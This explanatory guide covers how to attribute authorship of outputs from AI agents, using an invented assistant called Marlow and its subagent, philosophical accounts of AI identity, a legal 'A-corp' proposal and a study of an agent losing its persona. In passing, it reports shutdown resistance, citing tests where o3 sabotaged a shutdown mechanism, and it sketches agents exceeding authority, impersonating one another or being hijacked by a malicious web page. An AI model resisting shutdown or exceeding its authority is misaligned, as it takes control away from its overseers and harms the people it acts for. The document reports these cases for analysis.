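# How to attribute authorship of outputs produced by AI agents

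## What an AI agent is made of, and six ways an output can be its own

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can take several steps towards a task. Agents write reports, computer code and messages, and the people who receive this work often need to know whose it is so they can get an error corrected, give credit or judge how far to trust the next piece. This is usually easy to tell with a human writer, because the same person takes the assignment, chooses the words and signs the work. An agent's output can pass through several programs and more than one model, so the assignment may go to one of them, the words may come from another, and the name on the output may belong to neither.

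In an invented example, a software firm gives its staff an assistant called Marlow. An engineer, Dana, asks Marlow for a report on weaknesses in the firm's login system, and Marlow starts a second agent, security-writer, to draft it. The firm has set up both agents to run on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. But a safety check stops the drafting request, and Anthropic's servers pass it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which nobody at the firm picked. Security-writer returns the draft as a file, Marlow adds a two-line note, and Dana receives a report with "Marlow" at the bottom of the page. Whose report is it?

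### From the request to the delivered text

Dana's message goes first to the harness, the software around the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the harness as what calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. A language model alone can only continue a text, so it needs a harness to open a file or send an email. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that developers who test "an agent" are testing the harness and the model together.

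The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it generates anything. The system prompt comes first and contains privileged instructions from the developer. Marlow's might contain its name, a request for a courteous tone and an instruction to sign every report. Dana's message, any earlier conversation and whatever the tools have fetched come after it. The name, voice and role make up the persona, the character in which the agent speaks. The persona has the most visible effect on the finished report, and it is easy to change. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes confident, insecure, kindly and arrogant versions of one assistant, made with only minor changes to the opening of the prompt and its examples.

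The model then reads the context. A model is a trained network, defined by its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one and adds it to the context. This repeats until the turn ends. In a chat, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model*, developers lay out the context as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model completes the Assistant's turn, somewhat as a novelist writes lines for a character. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this picture explains. Attribution needs only the distinction between model and character, because one model can write for many characters and several models can write for one character in turn. The model's own mark on the report is in the choice of words,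 which is much harder for a reader to see than a signature.

A run is one execution of an agent, from start to stop. A transcript is the complete record of a run, including every output, tool call and intermediate result. A thread is a conversation that can continue across runs. Dana may pick it up again tomorrow in a new run, with today's messages back in the context. A thread can also use more than one model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on which part of an AI system might count as an individual mind, gives the example of a service that moves a single conversation between a standard model and a reasoning model.

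Security-writer is a subagent, an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. According to Anthropic's manual page *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in the coding tool Claude Code works in its own context, under its own system prompt, and returns only a summary to the main conversation. If Dana's firm used a similar set-up, security-writer's transcript would contain the searches and false starts behind the report, while Marlow's would show the request it sent and the result it received.

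Claude Code chooses a subagent's model by checking four settings in a fixed order: an environment variable on the machine, a parameter the main agent passes with the task, the subagent's definition file, and the model of the main conversation. The definition file alone therefore doesn't establish which model ran. The subagent's name may not identify a single definition file either. If two files in one directory both declare the name security-writer, Claude Code loads only one of them, and which one depends on the order in which the file system reads them.

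A router chooses which agent or model receives a request. Many ChatGPT users encountered one in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picked between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and any preference stated explicitly in the prompt. Once a user hit a usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over.

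The switch in Dana's case was a fallback, the replacement of a model that has refused, failed or come under a restriction. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how this works for developers. When a safety classifier declines a request and the developer has set the fallback option to "default", Anthropic's servers rerun the request on the model Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal. The response's `model` field gives the name of the model that answered, and a marker shows each point where the output switches from one model to another. If the refusal comes partway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the first one's text, so two models can write a single paragraph. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model. Those responses have no marker because no model declined the request, so a developer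 who searches the log only for markers will miss the change.

Users of Anthropic's own apps get a notice and a label naming the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Material the user never typed, such as a web search result or a file, can trigger the switch. Dana is using her firm's interface, so she will see a label only if the firm's developers decided to display one.

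Reconstructing all this later depends on what was logged. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. Its *Gen AI* lists separate fields for an agent's name, its identifier, the conversation, the system instructions, the model that the application requested and the model that responded. One record of an agent's invocation can hold the name, the conversation and both models. But the format is still in development, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* only recommends recording the responding model and makes recording the input messages optional, so a firm could follow the convention and keep no copy of what its agents read.

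Credentials also leave a trace, and *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sorts them by what they identify. A hash of the weights (a short fingerprint computed from the file) identifies the model, and a hash of the system prompt identifies the configured agent. A short-lived certificate identifies one running process among possibly thousands with the same configuration. An access token traces authority back to the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. None of these guarantees anything about the report itself. The certificate, for example, authenticates the process but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next.

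### The six criteria

A criterion is a rule for deciding from such facts whose output something is. Six criteria cover the senses in which people call an output an agent's own.

| Criterion | The output is an agent's own if... | The fact that makes this true |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | it carries the agent's name and speaks in its voice | How the delivered text presents its speaker |
| Routing | the task went to that agent, or the result went out through its channel | The assignment and the delivery |
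| Process lineage | the agent's run produced it | The chain of runs, handovers and inputs from which the text descends |
| Model identity | the agent's model generated the tokens | Which weights computed the probabilities |
| Authored text | the agent wrote the words itself and did not copy, relay or receive them | Where the wording originated |
| Human designation | a person or institution has named the agent as author | The act of naming |

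Some of these are easy to confuse. A signature, for example, can belong to the persona or be a designation. If the model signs the report "Marlow" because the system prompt asks it to, the signature belongs to the persona. If Dana's manager files the report and types "Marlow" into the author field, a human has designated an author. Model identity and authored text can also differ when an agent copies text. Suppose Marlow had repeated the draft word for word in its reply instead of attaching the file. Marlow's model, Opus 5, would then have generated every token Dana read, but the wording would have come from security-writer.

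### What a criterion returns

Let *O* be the set of outputs and *A* the set of agents under consideration. A criterion is a function *c* that maps each output *o* in *O* to *c(o)*, the subset of *A* containing the agents to which *o* belongs. An "output" here is a text as some process produced and delivered it on a particular occasion, along with its history. The characters alone don't identify an output, since two agents can write the same sentence independently.

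The set *c(o)* can have one member, several or none. Let *A* contain just Marlow and security-writer, and let *o* be the report without its covering note. Persona returns Marlow. Process lineage returns both agents if it counts every run in the chain, and security-writer alone if it counts only the run that produced the draft. Model identity arguably returns the empty set, because the firm configured both agents for Opus 5 but Opus 4.8 generated the draft. It returns security-writer if an agent's model is whichever model served the request, so the criterion needs to define an agent's model before anyone applies it. Human designation returns the empty set until a person or institution names one of the two agents.

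An empty answer is different from an unknown one. If the firm has deleted its logs, nobody can now work out which run produced the report, but some run did, so process lineage still has a value.

The membership of *A* is also open to dispute. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) distinguishes six coherent framings of an AI self (weights, instance, collective, lineage, character and scaffolded system), and each would give *A* different members.

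The phrase "the author" presupposes exactly one author, but who that is depends on the criterion used. Dana can say that Marlow wrote the report, the developer who debugs it can say that security-writer did, and both can be right because they are using different criteria. Naming the criterion removes that ambiguity, but even then there may not be exactly one author.

Leaving the criterion unstated can do practical damage. Suppose Dana gives the report a poor rating and the firm's software attaches it to the name Marlow. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that such scores mislead because an agent has many parts, including the model, system prompt, tool permissions and memory, and a developer can change any of them without changing the name. They conclude that reputation systems are structurally unsuited to agents. That seems too strong for a firm that freezes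 an agent's configuration and logs every change to it. But Dana's rating goes wrong even if nothing changes, because the software assigned it by persona, and the fault may lie in security-writer's instructions or with Opus 4.8.

### Responsibility, ownership and detection

Suppose the report overlooks a flaw and an intruder exploits it. Responsibility for the harm depends on who had a duty to prevent it and who was able to. It might fall on Dana, who didn't check the report, or on the developer who switched on the fallback, though neither wrote any of the report. Knowing which agent produced the faulty passage helps an investigator find these people, but it doesn't establish who is to blame. Marlow could satisfy all six criteria and still not be something a court can hold liable. Otsuka and colleagues note that AI agents have no legal personhood and report that no jurisdiction has established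 a liability framework for autonomous ones. On their reading, the European Union's AI Act classifies risk but doesn't assign responsibility when a delegated agent acts outside its mandate.

Ownership concerns who may copy, sell or license the text. Even when a human writes a text, the owner can be someone else. US copyright law treats an employer as the author of what an employee writes within the scope of the job, and a contract can transfer the rights in a text without changing who composed it. The legal owner of Dana's report, if there is one, may be someone a transcript would not show working on it.

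Finally, detection means determining whether a human or a machine made a text, which involves several questions. The task instructions in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) require a judge to say separately who originated the ideas and who wrote the prose, and each answer may be a human, an AI model or both. Separate tasks require identifying the particular model or human. Even a correct model name would not identify the agent running on it. Disclosure statements usually indicate whether a writer used AI but rarely explain how, or at what point in the work, as Xexéo (2026) observes in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*. A note on Dana's report saying "written with AI" would be true, but it would apply equally to Marlow and security-writer.

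## Deciding what the attribution is for and what will count as one agent

Before Dana asks whose report it is, she should know what she wants to do with the answer. A developer who has to correct a mistake needs to find the run where it occurred, but a run's identifier doesn't help a client who asks who wrote the report. The purpose largely determines which of the six criteria to use, but not how many agents there are to choose from. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers count agents differently.

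### Matching the criterion to the purpose

Credit should go to whoever did the work. Suppose Dana's manager admires a paragraph about password resets, which security-writer copied unchanged from an audit that a colleague, Priya, wrote last year. Attribution by persona would credit Marlow, and attribution by model identity would credit Opus 4.8. Attribution by authored text would credit Priya, provided the candidates include people. Authored text works less well when the credit is for an idea. If an agent discovers a flaw and sends another agent a one-line note to write up, the first agent has done the valuable part but written almost none of the words, so attribution by process lineage is fairer to it.

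Suppose the report warns of a weakness that the firm fixed in March. Security-writer summarised its material accurately, but its search tool had fetched an old design document, and the mistake will come back in every report until someone deletes that document. A developer who relies on authored text will look for the fault in security-writer and may spend a day rewriting its instructions. With process lineage, she can trace the mistake to the document, because process lineage covers the inputs to a run as well as the runs. It also covers the switch to Opus 4.8, which could explain a different mistake.

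Liability has to fall on a person or an organisation. Process lineage comes closest to identifying them, if an investigator follows it past the agents to the principal they were working for. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a break-in where the logs show an agent that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". They think it would be naive to conclude that Anthropic ordered the break-in, because a user's malice or mistake is a more likely cause. The name is also weak evidence, since agents can impersonate one another and a new instance costs almost nothing to start. An investigator who relied on persona or model identity would therefore look in the wrong place.

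People use a reputation to predict future work from past work, so it has to attach to something that stays the same in between. *This Is So Claude!* describes an account on which an AI system remains the same system as long as it is equally trustworthy in the same contexts, whatever physically realises it. That is close to what a buyer of security reports cares about, but it's hard to apply because nobody knows in advance whether an update has changed how trustworthy an agent is. Process lineage, tied to a particular version of the agent's model, instructions and tools, is a workable substitute. Reputation should not attach to a persona, because a supplier whose agent has collected bad ratings can rename it and sell the same agent with a clean record.

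Attribution is sometimes used to find out whether two outputs are independent. Say Dana asks another agent, checker, to review the report, and checker finds nothing wrong. If each agent misses a given flaw with probability *p*, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If *p* = 0.1, the chance is 1% with no correlation, 5.5% with *ρ* = 0.5, and 10% with *ρ* = 1, in which case the review has added nothing. Counted by persona, Dana has two opinions, because checker has its own name and its own run. From the model identity, she can learn that both agents may run on the same network and so share its blind spots, but not the value of *ρ*. She would have to estimate that by testing both agents on known flaws, and she should do so even when the models differ, because different models often learn from similar text.

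Finally, a reader may want to know what they are reading. If Dana forwards the report to a client from her own email account, routing attributes it to Dana, and the client will take the warnings as the judgement of an engineer they have worked with for years. Authored text corrects this with a statement that an AI agent wrote the report. Human designation can add the name of a person who answers for it. A full lineage would also be accurate, but it would list forty tool calls, which is more detail than most clients want.

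| Purpose | Criterion to use | A choice that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Giving credit | Authored text for wording, process lineage for ideas | Model identity, when the model copied a colleague's paragraph |
| Repairing a fault | Process lineage, including inputs | Authored text, when an old document caused the mistake |
| Assigning liability | Process lineage, continued to the principal | Persona, when an agent chose or stole its name |
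| Building a reputation | Process lineage, tied to a version of the agent | Persona, when a supplier renames a bad agent |
| Judging independence | Model identity, plus whatever else the outputs share | Persona, when two names run on one model |
| Informing a reader | Authored text, plus human designation for who answers for it | Routing, when a person forwards an agent's work |

### Models, machines and conversations

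All of these criteria identify agents, so anyone applying them has to decide what counts as one agent. For example, they must decide whether Dana is talking to the same Marlow if she reopens the conversation tomorrow, and whether one agent or two wrote a paragraph if a fallback changed the model halfway through.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks what a user is addressing when typing to a chatbot. He calls it a quasi-agent, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix lets him describe its behaviour without first settling whether it has a mind. According to *Where is the Mind?*, he considers four main candidates. The first is the model itself. The second is a physical instance, which is a copy of the model on particular hardware. The third is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the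 hardware. The fourth is a thread, which is a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation's context from the one before.

Chalmers rejects both the model and the hardware as Dana's interlocutor. Opus 5 takes part in many conversations at once, and what it reads in one doesn't reach the others. If the model were her interlocutor, it would both know and not know about her firm's login system. If the hardware were, Dana could be talking to a different interlocutor with each message, because a service can send each message in a conversation to a different machine. An online shopping basket also moves between servers, but it keeps its contents and nobody thinks the customer has a new basket each time.

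A virtual instance survives a change of hardware but ends when the model changes. A thread survives both changes. Chalmers accepts the thread view, in which the interlocutor is a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which each office worker has one body but two sets of memories, one for work and one for home.

*Where is the Mind?* defends the virtual instance instead, even though this means that a conversation contains more than one mind if the model changes partway through. The defence depends on attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when processing later ones. While one model handles the conversation, attention carries organised information forward, and the paper takes this to support a kind of psychological continuity. A replacement model receives the same text but has to build its own internal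 representation of it.

Dana's spliced paragraph therefore has one author if we count threads and two if we count virtual instances. A developer looking for the cause of a mistake should count virtual instances, because the splice could have introduced it. Dana should count threads if she only wants to know whether she can refer back to yesterday's discussion.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the search for where the interlocutor physically exists interesting but ultimately a dead end. That may be right about minds, but for attribution the answer changes how many authors a text has. Researchers can identify patterns in a model's internal activity that control a trait such as sycophancy, and *Where is the Mind?* uses regions of that activity to mark off possible minds. On one version, a mind is the stretch of a virtual instance that stays within a persona's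 region. On another, it is all such stretches of the same model, across every conversation. *This Is So Claude!* objects that a means of controlling a trait doesn't establish the boundaries of a mind, and that people who talk about "an AI" almost certainly don't mean a region of activation space. That is a serious drawback for an attribution that has to make sense to a client.

### The character in the conversation

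The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through a conversation in the way the thread view requires. Keeling and Street (2026) quote and answer his argument in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Birch points out that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event. Ten exchanges might go to ten implementations of the model in ten data centres. Many models also contain several sub-networks and send different inputs through different ones. Only the written record continues, and Birch thinks a record is too little to make one person out of many. He compares the conversation to seeing a new doctor at every appointment. Even if the new doctor has read complete notes of every earlier visit, she isn't the old doctor. On his view, the companion who seems to be present throughout is an illusion, though he allows that momentary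 mental states could occur within a single processing step.

Keeling and Street begin with the example of the two doctors. Notes aren't enough to make the second doctor continuous with the first, but having all the same memories and dispositions plausibly would be. Two running copies of one model are duplicates in that sense, which answers the point about data centres. The reply doesn't cover a service that switches between different models, and they concede that on its own it would mean that some conversations have a lasting character and others don't.

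Their main reply is that Birch wrongly assumes the character would have to be inside the model. They locate it in the exchange between the user and whatever models are responding. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if a description that uses it is more efficient than a complete record of the physical details. In the computer simulation Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, and some groups of cells form a "glider" that travels across the grid. An observer who tracks the glider can predict the grid without computing every cell. Similarly, a user who scolds an assistant for condescension can predict that it will apologise profusely if it is condescending again, without knowing anything about the hardware. On this view, if the prediction still works after a new model takes over, the character has survived the change.

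Many characters fail this test. In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, one player may speak as a queen and another as a bard, and each predicts the other's moves by thinking about what the queen or the bard wants. But the two players' own minds explain everything in the game, including the moments when someone breaks character, so there is no need to count four minds. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot is different because there is no good evidence of a coherent mind in the model that plays the assistant. They also contrast it with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users who guess whether a chatbot will refuse a request can check by asking it, whereas two castaways who separately tried to predict Wilson's opinions would have nothing to correct their guesses.

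The argument depends on Dennett's account of mental states, which Keeling and Street adopt for the sake of argument. They also assume that psychological predictions of a chatbot beat the alternatives, and they offer thought experiments rather than measurements. For attribution, their account fits the persona criterion well. It explains how "Marlow" can name something that Dana deals with over time, and experiments on persona loss could test whether Marlow survives a switch from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. But the account fits the drafting badly. Keeling and Street say that an instruction as thin as "You are a pirate" may produce nothing that counts as a character, and that a sudden jailbreak, a prompt that overrides a model's training, may replace one character with another. Security-writer has a short job description and no personality, so it might not count as a character, even though it wrote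 the report.

### Several boundaries, and what two outputs share

*This Is So Claude!* describes six framings of an AI self, and each gives Dana's firm a different way to count agents. If the agent is the weights, Marlow and checker are one agent whenever they run on the same model. If it is the instance, tomorrow's run is a new agent. If it is the character, it can remain the same agent while the models change. Under the lineage framing, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are stages of one agent. Under the scaffolded system framing, the agent includes the memory and tools, and perhaps the subagents. Under the collective framing, many running copies count as one agent.

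None of these boundaries is correct for every use. Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, presents a similar problem because its trunks look like separate trees but grow from one root system. Someone buying timber will count trunks, and someone treating a root disease will count one tree. With AI systems, the choice can affect policy. Arbel and colleagues note that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. They argue that keeping the weights won't have the desired effect if the goals belong to a conversation or a swarm. The choice also limits what an agent can usefully say about itself. A model asked "did you write this?" may take "you" to mean the weights, the conversation or the character, and its interpretation tends to follow the wording of the question.

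When the purpose is to judge independence, it is often better to stop counting agents and list what two outputs have in common. People who call two AIs "the same" may have any of these in mind:

| Shared feature | Two outputs share it if... |
|---|---|
| Weights | the same network generated both, or, in a looser sense, two networks that developers trained further from one original |
| Context | the model had the same text in front of it |
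| Activations | both depend on the same intermediate numbers, which the model computed as it read |
| Memory | the processes behind them could read the same store of notes |
| Reward | training scored them together |
| Role in training | they come from the same kind of training task, such as writing code or criticising it |

Small decisions in the harness can change how much two outputs share. Suppose an agent writes some code, and the harness then adds an instruction at the end of the context to look for security flaws. The model can draw on the activations behind the code when it writes its critique. If something in the original request had inclined it to plant a flaw, the same signal is available during the review. If the harness instead puts a new system prompt at the front, the model has to recompute everything after it, because each activation depends on the preceding text. The code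 and the critique then no longer share activations, although they still share weights and most of their text. A critique from a different model without access to the original request would share even less with the code.

Reward and activations can come apart inside a single transcript. Imagine a model that plays all three sides of a game, red, blue and green, while its trainers reward each side for its own success. To keep it simple, let each move be one token. A common training method, the policy gradient, adjusts the model's weights *θ* in the direction

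Σₜ *R*ᵢ₍ₜ₎ ∇_θ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the move at turn *t*, *h*ₜ is the transcript so far, π_θ is the probability the model gives the move, and *R*ᵢ₍ₜ₎ is the reward of the side that made it. If red scores 1, blue 0 and green −1, training makes red's moves more likely, leaves blue's alone and makes green's less likely. Nothing in the formula directly rewards red for helping green, so there are three players if we count by reward.

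The three sides are hard to separate by their activations. When the model chooses green's move, it attends to activations it computed while reading red's earlier moves, so green's reward also changes how the model computes those activations. The processing after the last layer's attention affects only the current move, so only one colour's reward shapes it. Training pushes everything before that to be useful to all three sides, unless the trainers block the gradients from passing between colours.

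So three players with competing scores can share most of their thinking. If red and green both said that a plan was safe, an observer should hesitate to count that as two opinions. For finding out which moves served the same goal, separating the players by reward is better. Conversely, trainers could let models from two companies alternate turns and reward them as one player. The models would then share a context and a reward but no weights or activations.

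### Thin identity, thick identity and the A-corp

The law needs to count agents when they cause harm. Arbel and colleagues illustrate how hard this can be with a story set in 2030. A user lets a Claude agent improve her home internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a GPT-7 service, small Qwen agents, the household's Alexa and an outside mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later the FBI arrives, because her network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and every remaining system claims to have stayed within its instructions. It is unclear whether the original Claude and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and whether the GPT-7 modules count separately if they were working on the same plan.

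Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal, so that a court can ask whether that person was careless or malicious. Thick identity distinguishes the agents from one another as lasting units with stable, coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because people can't foresee or supervise every decision they delegate. They compare the situation to a shop employee committing a murder. Sometimes the employer should pay, but a legal system that could never punish the employee would do little to deter him.

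Punishment only works if it reaches whoever has the goal. In the paper's example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to treat them as a single agent. An agent's boundaries should therefore follow its goals, whatever model or machine it runs on.

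Their solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. When someone set one up, an AI manager would receive a secret cryptographic key to issue limited tokens to other agents. One copy of Claude might be allowed to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check an agent's digital certificate against a public register before dealing with it. An action would legally count as the A-corp's if the agent had a valid certificate, and not if it had none. With a valid certificate, the A-corp couldn't argue that a subagent had exceeded its authority.

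This is a convincing answer to the thin problem, at least for agents that carry a certificate. Browsers already check websites' identities in a similar way, and the chain of tokens would lead from an action to an owner. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough, since a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had the chance to check its credentials, and some businesses would prefer not to ask. They want the law to require registration eventually. Even then, a certificate would only show who authorised an action. An agent tricked by a malicious web page would still sign correctly. And if Marlow and security-writer belonged to the same A-corp, a client could use the certificate on Dana's report to find out whom to sue, but not which of the two wrote it.

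Arbel and colleagues make a bolder claim about thick identity. They say that A-corps would organise themselves into coherent agents, without anyone having to know what the AIs inside them wanted. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager has reason to guard its key. Suppose one Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another wants the same traveller to go to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second look up taxi prices and give it more authority only as trust grows. Managers who misjudge how much to trust other agents will see rivals spend the A-corp's assets. In time, incoherent A-corps will run out of money, leaving only coherent ones.

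The incentive half of this argument assumes part of what it is meant to explain. A manager will only protect assets for next year if its goals last until then, and a manager that is a series of runs, possibly on changing models, may not have goals that last. The paper's evidence doesn't settle whether they would. Its online simulation shows models changing their behaviour as the stated legal payoffs change, which is different from pursuing one goal for months. The paper also cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Among models that already resisted shutdown, resistance grew when the prompt said that the machine held the only copy of the model. This suggests that the boundary of the self affects behaviour. But if one sentence in a prompt can change behaviour that much, the goals behind it may not be stable enough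 to hold an organisation together.

Selection can work without wise managers, but only if incoherent A-corps fail because they are incoherent. Human owners could keep an incoherent one running by putting in more money. They could also close a coherent one, and Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might withdraw its assets and dissolve it if the AI's goals diverged from the owner's. The A-corps that survive would then be the ones useful to their owners. Ordinary companies often make a profit while their departments work against each other, and there is no obvious reason A-corps couldn't do the same.

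Arbel and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that the paper treats AIs as people. They answer that their claims are only about behaviour, which is fair, but the behavioural evidence for their argument is still thin. The second is that an AI might behave well only until it had enough power to stop. They reply that A-corps would keep the AI's resources where courts could seize them, make lawful trade more attractive than going rogue, and give other A-corps a reason to defend the legal order. This works only while the courts and the other A-corps remain stronger than the one that goes rogue. The third is that A-corps would shift wealth and power from people to AIs. They answer that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments can tax A-corps and voters can restrict them, but this doesn't bear on whether an A-corp would be coherent.

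They also name internal dysfunction, criminals who switch identities and catastrophic one-off harms as important objections, but don't answer them. Switching identities is the most damaging of these for attribution. An A-corp that expected to lose a lawsuit could run down its assets while the same model, with the same instructions, started work under a new registration. The cost of registering and funding each A-corp would slow this down, and courts can sometimes reverse transfers made to cheat creditors. But the register would still list two agents, even though both had the same goals.

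## Attributing by the name and voice an output carries

Dana's report has "Marlow" at the bottom, which goes most of the way to making it Marlow's under the persona criterion. But the criterion asks for Marlow's voice as well, and a name can stay on the page after the voice has gone. A footer template would print "Marlow" under anything. To check that the two belong together:

1. Find the persona that the system prompt set, in the version that applied at the time.
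2. Confirm that the model received it on the turn that produced the output.
3. Work out who "I" refers to, and ask the agent if it is still running.
4. Compare the voice, and anything the speaker claims to remember, with the persona's record.

The persona is usually easy to find. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal agents that keeps the persona in a file called SOUL.md, separate from the current conversation and long-term memory. Dana's firm would have a similar block of text for Marlow. But a file like this only records how the developers wanted the agent to speak. The model's input for a particular message may have been different, and the developers may not know.

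### The assistant that stopped being Paul

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes Paul, a personal assistant that ran around the clock on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the chat service Discord. A scheduler also sent it regular "heartbeats", automated messages telling it to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026 the user greeted it and got a reply that referred to Paul as someone else and denied having direct access to Discord. The user answered, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the next reply sounded like Paul again.

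The agent lost its persona because of a fault in the gateway, the program that passed messages between Discord and the harness. The gateway supplied the persona with the command that started a session but not with the command that resumed one, and the harness didn't keep the persona between calls. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters in the first request to 27,478 in the second. The missing text was exactly what the gateway had added, while all 21 messages of history remained. From the second turn onwards, the model could therefore read everything Paul had said but had no instruction to be Paul. Fraile Navarro had first thought that the heartbeats gradually crowded the persona out, but the agent never failed in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including a word-for-word replay of the original conversation.

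The main experiment compared "anchored" sessions, which received the persona on every turn, with "unanchored" ones, which received it only on the first. Each session went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a person greeted Paul. A reply counted as a failure if it contained the code that acknowledges a heartbeat, didn't recognise that the user was on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else. Of the 40 unanchored sessions, 37 failed, while none of the 20 anchored sessions did. Twenty sessions without a failure would, on their own, be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%, but the 46 earlier tests also had no failures, which makes a rate that high unlikely.

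All ten sessions in the group with a single heartbeat failed. Sessions with more heartbeats failed about as often, but in a different way. Half the agents answered the greeting with only the acknowledgement code after one heartbeat, but after fifteen, none did, and the agents instead explained that the message was for Paul.

The persona sometimes persisted without the prompt. One follow-up replaced the heartbeats with a conversation with a person that was full of Paul's character, and none of the 20 unanchored sessions then treated Paul as someone else. So the history can sustain a persona for at least one turn after the prompt is gone. Heartbeats are automated and contain almost nothing personal, so the follow-up changed two things at once, and it's unclear what made the difference. Restoring the prompt brought Paul back in all ten sessions that regained it at the greeting and in all five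 that lost and regained it within one conversation.

### Represented and enacted identity

In the original incident, the user's correction seemed to fix the problem, but in the experiments the same correction restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. One agent that didn't recover treated the correction as part of a conversation between the user and Paul, and therefore not its concern.

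Agents that seem to recover are a bigger problem for attribution because the conversation looks normal again. In a separate follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had returned to normal conversation and 17 anchored agents, "who am I talking to right now?"

| Who "I" was in the reply | Typical answer | Recovered agents | Anchored agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul, with the model as what he runs on | Paul, with Opus 4.5 underneath | 1 | 17 |
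| Claude, with Paul as a label | Claude, and "Paul" is the bot's name | 4 | 0 |
| Claude, with no claim to be Paul | Claude | 13 | 0 |

These counts come from a secondary coding scheme that Fraile Navarro devised after the coders had disagreed. Under the scheme fixed in advance, 0 of 18 recovered agents identified as Paul, against 15 of 17 anchored ones. That scheme was unclear about how to code a reply that mentioned both Paul and the model, and three AI coders put the anchored figure anywhere from 6 to 17. A second version counted only replies that claimed to be Paul without mentioning the model, and no reply in either group qualified. The third version, used in the table, codes each reply by which identity holds the first person, and all three coders agreed on every reply. It deserves some suspicion because it was chosen after seeing the data, but the gap between the groups is also large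 under the original scheme.

In another follow-up, the greeting omitted the name "Paul". Ten unanchored agents replied without treating Paul as someone else, and all ten said they were Claude when asked directly. Only the name in the greeting had exposed the change of identity.

Fraile Navarro distinguishes a *represented* identity, which is available somewhere in the context, from an *enacted* one, which the agent speaks as. After the gateway fault, Paul was represented in the message history, but the agent usually enacted Claude. The conversation never broke off, so someone who counts agents by threads would say the user talked to one agent throughout, but someone who counts characters would say Paul had gone.

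The persona criterion attributes a text to the speaker it presents, so a friendly reply under Paul's name still counts as Paul's. But the user can't safely extend that attribution to the next message, because the agent may no longer be following the instructions that made Paul predictable.

Evidence can also be missing from the chat window. The old gateway stripped the acknowledgement code from the beginning and end of each reply and sent nothing if no other text remained. It would have dropped 9 of the 37 failed replies and delivered the other 28, 19 of them without the code that revealed the fault. A checker therefore needs the raw requests and replies. OpenTelemetry's logging format has a field for the system instructions, and a firm that fills it in on every turn can later check whether they included the persona.

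All of this comes from one model and one software set-up, with small groups and heartbeats that arrived much faster than they would in daily use. Three months after the incident, though, other people independently reported the same fault in OpenClaw, the open-source agent software on which Paul's harness was built. Its developers now send the persona on every turn by default but have kept the old behaviour as an option.

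A persona can also fade while its prompt is still in place. Li and colleagues (2024), cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), found significant drift from the instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested cause is that the system prompt gets a shrinking share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in long coding sessions across 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing old messages with a summary, as many harnesses do when the context fills up, didn't reliably undo the drift. The anchored Paul sessions were short, so their perfect record doesn't show that a persona will hold through a week of work.

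### Asking who "I" is

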